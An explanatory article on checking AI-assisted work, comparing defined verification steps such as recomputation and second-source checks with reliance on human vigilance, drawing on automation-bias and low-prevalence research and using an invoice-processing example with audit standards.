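# Checking AI-assisted work: verification steps compared with human vigilance

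## What a verification step is and how it differs from paying attention

Checking AI-assisted work means finding errors in what an AI system has drafted, extracted, calculated or classified before anyone acts on them. Organisations can either ask a person to read the output attentively or compare it with something else in a defined way and record whether the two agree. People often call both methods "review".

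Suppose an AI system reads a supplier's invoice and fills in a payment form. In one office, a manager tells a clerk to review the form carefully. The clerk looks at the name, date and total, finds nothing odd and approves it. In another office, software recalculates the total from the line items and compares it with the total the AI read. A sample invoice from OpenPeppol, the association behind a European specification for electronic invoices, lists seven days at €400, a credit of three days at €500, €25 for insurance and VAT at 25%. The lines come to €1,300, insurance brings that to €1,325, and VAT brings it to €1,656.25. If the AI reads the total as €1,565.25, the clerk has no particular reason to question it, because it is an ordinary amount for such an invoice, but the recalculation gives a mismatch every time.

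Rules of this sort are routine for invoices that already arrive as structured data. OpenPeppol's *BR-CO-10* requires the stated sum of the lines to equal the lines added together, and a breach counts as "fatal". OpenPeppol's *PEPPOL-EN16931-R120* requires each line to equal quantity times price, adjusted for charges and allowances. Neither rule depends on anyone paying attention. When an AI reads the invoice, the check on the total works only if the AI copied the total from the document. If it calculated the total from the lines it had read, a misread line would pass, because both sides of the comparison would contain the same mistake.

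### The terms

A verification step is a defined action that compares an AI output with something else and gives a result that can be recorded, such as match or mismatch. Vigilance is sustained attention by a person the organisation expects to notice errors while reading or approving output.

Three properties make something a verification step. It compares the output with something else, such as the line items, a contract or a second reading of the same page. It gives a result that someone can record and look up later. And it can fail even when the output looks plausible, because the result depends on the comparison. A signature on a form has only the recordable result, since a manager can sign a review whether or not they compared the figures with the ledger. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, says that evidence of a sign-off is, by itself, "little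 or no evidence" that a management review works.

A person can carry out a verification step. For example, a clerk can type the account number from the supplier's contract into a blank field and let the software compare it with the AI's entry. This takes some attention too, and a lazy clerk could copy the number from the AI's form. But the instruction is specific enough for a supervisor to tell whether the clerk followed it, which is hard to do with "review carefully". Auditors have long had names for such procedures. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, lists recalculation (checking the arithmetic), reperformance (independently carrying out a procedure again) and confirmation (a direct written reply from an outside party). Under the standard, asking the company's own staff is not sufficient evidence by itself that a control works.

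The EU's AI Act addresses both vigilance and verification in its article on human oversight of high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* calls for vigilance by requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it. Paragraph 5 is much closer to a verification step. It forbids acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses, but it doesn't specify what they should compare the identification with. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

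That tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any, is called automation bias. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, define it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It covers commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of error in aviation and task monitoring. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment with prescribing software, where participants acted on incorrect alerts and missed prescribing errors that triggered no alert.

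Over-reliance is acting on AI output that is wrong, which automation bias makes more likely. Some writers use the term more broadly. For example, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also counts inappropriate delegation of decisions. Over-reliance in the narrower sense is easier to count, and this definition separates the act from its cause. A clerk who conscientiously checks an account number the AI gave against an outdated supplier list, finds a match and pays the wrong account has over-relied on the AI without any automation bias.

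Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, and point out that any of these can occur without the others. A clerk may doubt the amount on an invoice but pay it anyway because there are forty more to process. Most of the studies in their review measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects, which would make sense if a warning raises some doubt but gives the person no way to settle it.

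The remaining terms concern particular checks and how to measure them.

| Term | Meaning | On an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Producing a figure or data entry again from the original inputs, without using the first result, and comparing the two | Working out the total again from the lines on the document |
| Second source | A record that did not come from the AI output or from the material that misled it, for confirming a fact | The account number in the supplier's contract |
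| Error correlation | The degree to which two checkers miss the same errors; zero if their misses are independent | Two readers both take a smudged 8 for a 3 |
| Interface cue | A mark, score, link or warning that directs the reviewer's attention but that the reviewer can ignore | A yellow border around a doubtful amount |
| Required confirmation | A step that the software makes the user complete before the work can proceed | Entering the account number again before payment |
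| Seeded error | A known error that someone puts into the work on purpose to measure how often a check catches it | A false total among the day's invoices |

### Why fluent output hides its errors

Reviewers have always treated clumsy wording, inconsistent formatting or a garbled character as a sign of deeper errors, and a careful finish as a sign of a careful author. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a rough draft of a scientific manuscript used to carry implicit signals about the effort behind the research, but AI-generated manuscripts look equally professional whatever their substance. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on checking AI results, calls AI output "plausible by construction".

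The best measurement comes from academic publishing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took preprints from three large repositories, estimated from the abstracts which ones had AI assistance, and scored the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. It used publication in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024 as a proxy for quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without AI assistance, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The study does not establish cause, its detection of AI use is imperfect, and the models used for those papers are now old. Still, the reversal is worse for reviewers than if complexity had simply stopped indicating quality, because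 anyone who still treated it as a sign of quality would be favouring the weaker papers.

Polishing can also erase differences between the original texts. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), a scoring model trained on human writing rated two comments 0.33 and 0.93. After a small language model polished both, the ratings fell to 0.04 and 0.01, and a moderator could no longer tell which writer was hostile. The experiment was about tone rather than facts, so it applies to factual checking only by analogy.

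In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed evaluators judging chatbots' factual answers. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. One chatbot confirmed a summit in Brussels that had never taken place, listed its outcomes, and added credible references about related topics. Because the study had three evaluators and used chatbots from early 2025, it is more useful for describing how such errors get through than for estimating how often they do. Fluency may also make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

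The same difficulty arises with invoice forms, though they contain hardly any prose. Older scanning software often made visible errors, such as a letter O in the middle of an amount. A language model will usually supply a clean, correctly formatted number whether or not it has read the page correctly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias among military cadets and the public, describes current AI errors in general as often "plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures". Comparing the sum of the line items with the stated total is useful here because the result doesn't depend on formatting.

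### Counting uncaught errors

An uncaught error is an error in AI output that passes every check and that someone then acts on. The expected number follows from a short formula:

uncaught errors = items × error rate × miss rate

The error rate is the share of items that the AI gets wrong. The detection rate is the share of those errors that a check catches, and the miss rate is the share it misses, so a detection rate of 70% means a miss rate of 30%.

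In an invented example, a company's AI reads 10,000 supplier invoices a month and gets 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. Each wrong invoice contains one error. The amount is wrong in 80, the bank details in 50, and the cost category (the budget heading under which the company books the expense) in 70. With no check, the miss rate is 100% and all 200 get through. If a check caught an assumed 70% of them, 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 60 would remain.

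A single miss rate hides differences between kinds of error, because a check that works on amounts may do nothing for bank details. If comparing line items with totals catches 90% of the wrong amounts, it still catches none of the other errors, since the arithmetic on those invoices is correct. It then misses 8 + 50 + 70 = 128 of the 200 errors, so its overall detection rate is 36%. The same check could accurately be described as catching 90% or 36%, depending on which errors are counted. Applying the formula to each kind of error separately and adding up the results is therefore safer.

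The formula also treats every error alike, though a wrong account number can send a whole payment to a stranger, while a wrong cost category distorts a budget report until somebody corrects it. And it leaves out false alarms, the correct outputs that a check flags as wrong. If the sum check wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,800 correct invoices (again an assumption), say because of rounding or an unusual discount, somebody would have to look at 98 false alarms as well as the 72 real errors it found, 170 in all.

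The miss rate of a clerk who reviews carefully has to come from experiments, not from the formula. There is some reason to expect it to be high. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, guidance for designers of AI products, notes that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, and the clerk in the example sees 49 correct invoices for every wrong one.

### Errors of content, omission and task

All 200 errors in the example are errors of content, meaning that the form contains a wrong value. Microsoft's guidance names two other kinds, missing information and correct answers that do not address what the user wanted. An error of omission leaves out something the output should contain, such as a line item from the second page or a discount for early payment. (This is an omission by the AI, not one of the human omission errors described in the automation-bias literature.) A wrong-task error is an output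 that may be accurate but does a different job from the one the user set.

Oliveira and colleagues report a clear case of an AI doing the wrong task. They asked about refunds for a delayed bus, and one chatbot based its answer on the rules for flights. In an accounts department, an AI may similarly mistake a payment reminder for a new invoice, and every figure on the form will still match the document.

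A check can catch an error only if it compares the output with something that differs from it at that point. The sum check catches a dropped line item because the total on the document still includes it. It misses a dropped early-payment discount, which isn't part of the total, and it also passes the payment reminder. To catch the reminder, the company has to compare the form with its record of earlier invoices or with the purchase order. Arithmetic can't detect invented citations, another kind of content error, which have turned up in consultancy reports. Careful reading can miss omissions, because a reader who goes through the output line by line sees every wrong value at least once but doesn't see a missing line.

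### What people still have to do

Someone has to decide what a verification step compares, and that decision can be wrong. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software for drones that had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof held for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and altitude, all at the same height, conditions under which the essay notes that aircraft would not need collision avoidance. The essay also treats consistency checks, such as confirming that inputs equal outputs, as necessary but not sufficient. An accounts department would make the equivalent mistake if it verified totals to the cent but never checked whether the goods arrived. OpenPeppol's specification accordingly calls for an invoice to carry enough information for the buyer to look up the order, the contract and the confirmed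 receipt of the goods.

Someone also has to deal with the mismatches, because a mismatch alone doesn't show which side is wrong. The AI may have misread the total, or the supplier may have added it up badly. In OpenPeppol's process, the customer approves the invoice, rejects it, or disputes part of it and asks the supplier for a credit note and a new invoice. *AS 1105* similarly requires auditors to resolve inconsistencies between sources and consider what else the inconsistencies affect. The regulator's 2013 alert directs auditors who test a review control to look at the steps for investigating differences, the threshold above which the company investigates, and whether the person in charge has the competence and authority to act.

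A verification step can still depend on vigilance when a person has to act on its result. If a clerk clears 170 mismatches by pressing "accept", the errors go through even though the comparison ran properly. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers, observes that calls for human oversight make users "the last line of defense" against AI failures. The paper on the prescribing experiment describes verification as the key to knowing when the software was right, but it also reports that the interventions tested by then, including those aimed at verification, had produced little success. A company can help the clerk check mismatches by showing both values side by side with the page they came from, and by asking for a reason before it releases the payment.

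## How many errors attentive reviewers catch

Whether a verification step is worth adding depends on how many errors a careful person would have caught without it. In three experiments, people working alone found between 44% and 63% of the errors planted in spreadsheets and financial documents, although looking for errors was their only task.

### Planted errors in spreadsheets and reports

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 information systems students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took care to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, which raised the figure to 83%. The groups only pooled what their members had already found, without finding any new errors, and one group omitted an error that a member had caught. The students were also overconfident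 when they inspected alone, so asking reviewers how thorough they have been is a poor way to estimate what they missed.

An earlier experiment produced a lower figure. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) asked 113 business students to find eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. The students found about half. Those who read it on paper found more errors than those who read it on a screen, but took longer. Seeing the formulas behind the numbers made no discernible difference, which is surprising because a formula is the natural place to look when a total seems wrong.

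FinED-Bench tests whether language models can find planted errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. As a human baseline, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) had two second-year finance students read 100 of the documents (*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*). The students caught 61% of the errors that took only general knowledge to spot, such as a date of 31 April. They caught 45% of those that took financial knowledge, such as confusing debt with equity, and 44% of those that took reasoning across the document, such as a tender whose bids open before the submission deadline. Weighted by how common each type is in the benchmark, the average is about 51%.

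Two students are a tiny sample. The benchmark also gives models credit only if they name both the right sentence and the right type of error. If He and colleagues scored the students the same way, some errors the students noticed will have counted as missed. About 84% of the errors the students flagged were real, and they missed roughly five errors for every false alarm.

None of these people were checking AI output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a task much closer to the work of an accounts department. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. (The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors.) Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the figure itself was garbled, for example by confused digits,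 and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be detected only by applying the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

### What these rates would mean for the invoices

If a clerk caught 63% of the 200 wrong invoices in the example, 74 would remain each month (200 × 0.37). The separate rates that Beck and colleagues measured for different kinds of error happen to give the same total, but they also show which errors would get through. The table applies their rate for garbled figures to wrong amounts, their rate for figures from the wrong cell to wrong bank details, and their rate for breaches of the reporting rules to wrong cost categories, on the assumption that the errors in each pair are equally easy to catch.

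| Error on the invoice | Errors a month | Assumed detection rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 80 | 82% | 14 |
| Wrong bank details | 50 | 77% | 12 |
| Wrong cost category | 70 | 31% | 48 |
| All | 200 | 63% | 74 |

Most of the uncaught errors would be wrong cost categories, but the 12 payments to the wrong accounts would probably do more damage than the other 62 errors combined.

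These rates may all overestimate how many errors a clerk would catch. Panko's students had eight errors to find in a single spreadsheet, and more than half of the figures Beck and colleagues used to score their participants were wrong, whereas only 2% of the clerk's invoices are wrong. The clerk also has little time. Checking 10,000 invoices over 21 working days means checking about 476 a day, which leaves one person working alone roughly a minute for each. The online workers spent about that long on a single figure, while the clerk has to check an amount, an account number and a cost category.

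On the other hand, an invoice is simpler than a spreadsheet full of formulas, and experienced clerks know their suppliers and may notice an unusual amount at once. The experiments tested students and online workers, not accounts staff. The 63% is a reasonable starting assumption, but a company's own reviewers may catch more or fewer errors. If they caught only 50%, as Galletta and colleagues found, 100 errors would remain instead of 74.

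### Rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% (summarised in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

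Two changes in behaviour explain the rise. People give up searching sooner, because nearly every search ends with nothing found, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. The second change is easier to see with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets from other items (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence the person demands (the criterion). Both follow from the hit rate H, the share of targets found, and the false-alarm rate F, where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

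sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

By the first formula, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 who misses 7% of targets raises a false alarm on 6.4% of the other items. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to report targets and misses 30% of them, false alarms drop to 0.7%, but the reviewer's ability to tell targets from other items is unchanged. When only 1% of items contain a target, this change reduces total mistakes from 6.4% of all items to about 1%. It still leaves a company worse off if a wrong payment loses it far more than a needless second look.

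A meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, supports this account. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards reporting nothing, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, a range that includes the 2% error rate in the invoice example.

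The effect may be weaker in an accounts department. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every item whether they had been right, and clerks seldom get such feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people did the opposite and counted more and more doubtful cases as targets. All this research concerns searching images, so it applies to reading invoices only by analogy.

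Still, the effect helps explain why better AI makes review harder. Suppose the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment held for invoices, and an AI improved from getting half of 10,000 invoices wrong to getting 1% wrong. Errors would fall by a factor of fifty, from 5,000 to 100, but uncaught errors would fall by a factor of less than twelve, from 350 to 30. The company would be much better off, but mostly because of the AI. Its reviewer, who used to find an error in about every second invoice, would now read about 143 invoices for each error found.

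People may also try less hard when they see confident AI predictions, as participants did in an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). These participants gave the predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they overrated their own information. So people can put less effort into checking even when they don't trust the AI very much.

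### Attention over time

The rarity of errors affects a reviewer from the first invoices of the day. The vigilance decrement is a separate problem, in which people catch less of what they are watching for the longer they watch. Kunar and colleagues describe the decrement as well documented in the laboratory, but cite research suggesting that it may not occur among professionals reading mammograms, perhaps because the work matters to them.

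Performance doesn't always decline over time in the laboratory either. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students watch a stream of letters for about fifteen minutes and press a button whenever an X followed an A. On average, the students did no worse in the last quarter than in the first, though fifteen minutes is short compared with a working day. Those whose performance held up best also tended to do better in a separate search for rare targets.

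People can also check AI output less carefully because they come to trust the system. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to judge whether pictures of fictitious tissue samples showed more dark or light cells. An AI made suggestions that were always wrong for one kind of sample. Among participants who knew nothing about its accuracy, errors on those samples rose between the first and second halves of the assisted stage, then fell once the AI was removed. Tired participants would not have recovered at that point, so growing trust is the better explanation. A break may help a tired clerk, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce trust built up over hundreds of correct invoices.

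Beck and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the time participants took, which averaged 71 seconds for each of the first three tables and 48 seconds for each of the rest. The drop could reflect practice rather than fading attention. The researchers couldn't tell whether accuracy also declined, because their software did not record the order of the later tables.

### Training and experience

Many organisations respond to such findings with training. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors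 in three of the six recommendations.

The doctors with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. They also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the digest NEJM Clinician. The scores are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the drop there was about 28 points.

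The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. But even after 20 hours of instruction that included critical evaluation, the doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice.

Experience in the work itself seems to offer more protection, though the evidence conflicts on how much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

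*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more. This is some reason for an accounts department to assign reviews to people who know the suppliers and the chart of accounts, rather than whoever is free. But it would be risky to assume that their experience makes other checks unnecessary.

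### Warnings and labels

The easiest remedy to add is an on-screen warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's familiar warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the diagnosis they had rejected. They changed their answer 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time when it was displayed prominently.

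This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so the experiment measured how readily students took advice, not whether they caught errors. The students were already ignoring most of the advice, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it, and the results were uncertain enough to be consistent with a substantial effect in either direction.

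Vicente and Matute found that warnings helped in their tissue-sample task. On samples where the AI was misleading, participants who knew nothing about its accuracy made errors 29% of the time during the assisted stage. The error rate was 20% among those told that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% among those told that 20% were wrong. In direct comparisons between groups, only the difference between 29% and 13% was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the stage. In a second experiment, a general statement that AI systems are fallible and can be biased also helped. In a third, people who used the AI after reading such a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

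The results may differ because anyone who doubted the AI about a tissue sample could look at the cells again, while the medical students had ambiguous cases and nothing more to consult. A warning might therefore prompt a clerk to check an amount against the page, but it is unlikely to help a clerk who doesn't know which cost category is right.

Labelling a result as the work of an AI is another way to encourage caution, but it can backfire. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed score of 5 out of 10, and said the score came from either a colleague or an AI. The score was always wrong. A list beside the work marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily calculate the fair score, which was 8 if four answers were correct and 2 if only one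 was.

When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair score if they believed an AI, rather than a colleague, had proposed it. Their average distance was 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 with the colleague label. The estimated difference in the researchers' regression was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who thought the AI competent were more inclined to accept its harsh score, and Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger, more highly qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge it.

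Even when the score carried a human colleague's name and every answer was already marked, the teachers were on average 1.39 points away from a result they could have reached by counting. Some may have disagreed with the marking scheme. But multiplying the number of correct answers by two would have exposed the wrong score every time, whatever its label. Megalokonomou, one of the three researchers, told Monash that it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong", and the team is now developing training that shows teachers where their judgement is likely to fail.

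### Pay, effort and motivation

A bonus for accuracy may not help reviewers catch more errors. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the participants may already have been doing their best. If they were already doing their best, more money would not have taught them the reporting rules behind the errors they missed most often.

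In the same experiment, some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). Whether that is a good result depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For bank details, where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, a form that lets the clerk approve with one click but requires five minutes of typing to reject is badly designed. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them.

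Reward has worked better when researchers tied it to the rare items. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people search for several targets, some much rarer than others, and earn points towards a lottery. Participants missed fewer of the rare targets when those were worth the most points, although rarity still affected their performance more than reward did. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reward restored the detection of rare targets, and two with contrary results. To pay people for finding wrong invoices, an employer would have to know which ones were wrong, which in practice means seeding errors.

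Appealing to people's sense of purpose can also help. Kunar and colleagues had volunteers without medical training look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which showed one. People who first read a passage about the harm done by missed diagnoses missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral description, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Criticism was less useful. Participants who were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, and that most people missed 20%, missed fewer but also raised more false alarms. When participants were told they were doing badly on both misses and false alarms, false alarms rose and misses did not reliably fall. Each group had only 20 people, and nobody tested whether the passage's benefit lasts.

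Telling people to slow down has a poor record. Peltier and Becker list several attempts to reduce the misses that occur because targets are rare, including forced delays before an answer, and most failed. Wolfe and colleagues raised detection by inserting short bursts in which targets were common and participants got feedback, but false alarms also increased. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues gives slightly more support to taking time. After adjusting for other differences, they found that people who spent longer were more accurate, though the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

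### Choosing the reviewers

Differences between reviewers can be larger than the effect of any of these remedies. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own experiment, five measures together explained more than half of the variation in how well people found rare targets. The best predictor was how well the same person did when targets were common. A short trial on documents with many errors could therefore help a company judge a reviewer before giving them the real work.

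Beck and colleagues had surveyed some of their participants about AI a week before the task. The sceptics were more accurate than the enthusiasts because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers had survey answers for fewer than half of the participants and did not assign attitudes at random, so making an enthusiast more sceptical might not bring the same benefit. But the result fits with the findings on the Greek teachers, among whom those more confident with technology deferred more. The colleague who is keenest on a new system often ends up supervising it, but may be the wrong person to check its output.

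### Legal duties to pay attention

Laws and professional rules still often rely on attentive people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to put a person between the system and the decision. Vicente and Matute point out that such legislation does not define adequate supervision or the competencies overseers need. An organisation also cannot know what share of errors an overseer catches just because that person is trained.

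Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer is therefore answerable for a citation that an AI has invented. Fear of a penalty may well lead to more careful reading, but a lawyer can still sign without looking up any of the cases cited.

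Kunar and colleagues tested a mild version of such a certification. Before searching for rare targets, some participants signed a pledge to search as well as they could and answer as accurately as possible. They missed fewer targets than people who had signed nothing when the task was to find a letter T among Ls, but not when it was to find cancers in mammograms. The researchers suggest that people who think they are looking for cancer are already motivated, so the pledge adds little. If that is right, a signature would help most with dull work such as approving invoices, and least in a court case, where the lawyer already has strong reasons to be careful. The pledge carried no penalty, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much a legal duty with sanctions would add.

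## Choosing a check for each kind of claim

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most garbled figures but only 31% of the errors that depended on the reporting rules. An instruction to "review the invoice" doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error, so an organisation does better to choose a check for each claim in the output. To do this, it splits the output into claims, sorts them by kind, and asks what would differ if each one were wrong. It then picks the easiest check that would show the difference and decides in advance what to do if there is a mismatch.

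### Splitting and sorting the claims

A claim here is any part of the output that can be wrong while the rest is right. An invoice form contains at least six claims: the supplier, invoice number, date, amount, account number and cost category. Claims are harder to see in prose. An AI-drafted report might say, "According to its annual report, the company's revenue rose 14% to £8.2 million, mainly because of its new product." The annual report has to exist and give the £8.2 million figure. The 14% is a calculation from that figure and the previous year's £7.2 million. The explanation is a judgement, unless the annual report gives it too. Someone who approves the sentence after finding £8.2 million in the annual report has not checked the percentage or the explanation.

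Most claims are calculations, data the AI transcribed from a document, facts found in a record, citations or judgements. Which kind a claim is depends partly on what records the organisation keeps. If every purchase order carries a cost category, the category on the invoice form is a fact found in a record, and software can check it against the purchase order. Without purchase orders, the category is a judgement about what the expense was for.

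Designers can do some of the splitting before the AI produces anything. In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes a hypothetical firm that uses AI to summarise board minutes. The firm's software first cuts the minutes into segments with fixed identifiers. The AI then has to cite a segment for everything in its summary, so a reviewer can trace each statement to a passage.

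Completeness is also a claim, and checking it means starting from evidence outside the output, because a list of the claims in an output can't include what the AI left out. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the British edition of ISA 500, illustrates this with unpaid bills. An auditor who tests the recorded bills will not find the ones nobody recorded, and has to start from suppliers' statements, later payments or deliveries with no matching invoice. Likewise, a clerk checking for dropped line items has to start from the document and look for each line on the form.

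### What would differ if the claim were wrong

An account number can be wrong in at least two ways. If the AI misread the invoice, anyone can find the error by checking the document. If the invoice was forged, the AI's copy matches it, and only the supplier or an older record has the right number. Rereading the invoice catches only the misreading. Comparing the number with the supplier's contract catches both errors, and takes little work if the company keeps account numbers where software can read them.

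An easy check is useful only if it can catch the kind of error in question. The check digits in an IBAN, the international format for account numbers, expose most misread characters with almost no effort, but they can't reveal that an account belongs to a fraudster, whose IBAN also has valid check digits.

The author checks the revenue figure against the company's annual report and notes the page number. If the figure is different or missing, the author corrects the sentence and recalculates the 14%.

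| Claim | Kind | What would differ if it were wrong | Check | On a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice: total is €1,656.25 | Calculation | The lines, insurance and VAT would give another total | Software works out the total again | A clerk looks at the page and disputes the invoice if the supplier added it up wrongly |
| Invoice: number is 4471 | Transcribed data | The page would show another number | Software compares a second reading of the page | A clerk enters the number from the page |
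| Invoice: account number | Fact in a record | The contract would show another account | Software compares the account on file | Payment waits until the supplier confirms through a known contact |
| Report: revenue rose 14% | Calculation | The two years' figures would give another percentage | The author recalculates it | The author corrects it and anything that relies on it |
| Report: revenue was £8.2 million, according to the annual report | Citation | The annual report would give another figure or none | The author finds the page | The author corrects or deletes the sentence |
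| Report: growth came mainly from the new product | Judgement | Sales by product might show growth elsewhere | The author compares product sales, if available | The author changes the explanation or removes it |

The company should decide what goes in the last column before the first mismatch occurs, because a clerk who finds a different account number on the afternoon of a payment run has a strong incentive to assume that the contract is out of date.

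### What auditors accept as evidence

ISA 500 lists the same audit procedures as PCAOB's *AS 1105*, and most of them also apply to AI output. Asking the AI whether it is sure is closest to inquiry, which neither standard accepts on its own. Inspection means examining a record or a physical asset, such as the annual report that the AI cited. A supplier that confirms its account number in writing provides external confirmation. If the AI misread a line item but added correctly, recalculation would miss the error, but reperformance would catch it because it includes reading the page again.

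Both standards also rank evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it alone, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Originals are more reliable than copies or digitised versions, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. A form that an AI fills in from an invoice is a converted document, so it is weak evidence of what the invoice contains until somebody checks the conversion. ISA 500 includes important exceptions to the ranking, since an outside source may not know the subject. For example, a sales representative at the supplier is independent of the buyer but may never have seen the supplier's bank details.

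*AS 1105* adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. Jin, Wang and colleagues ran into this problem at the Singaporean bank OCBC, as described in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026). They had AI models read each financial document five times and treated agreement between the readings as a sign that a value was correct. This was generally no better than asking a model once how confident it was, because a model often made the same mistake every time.

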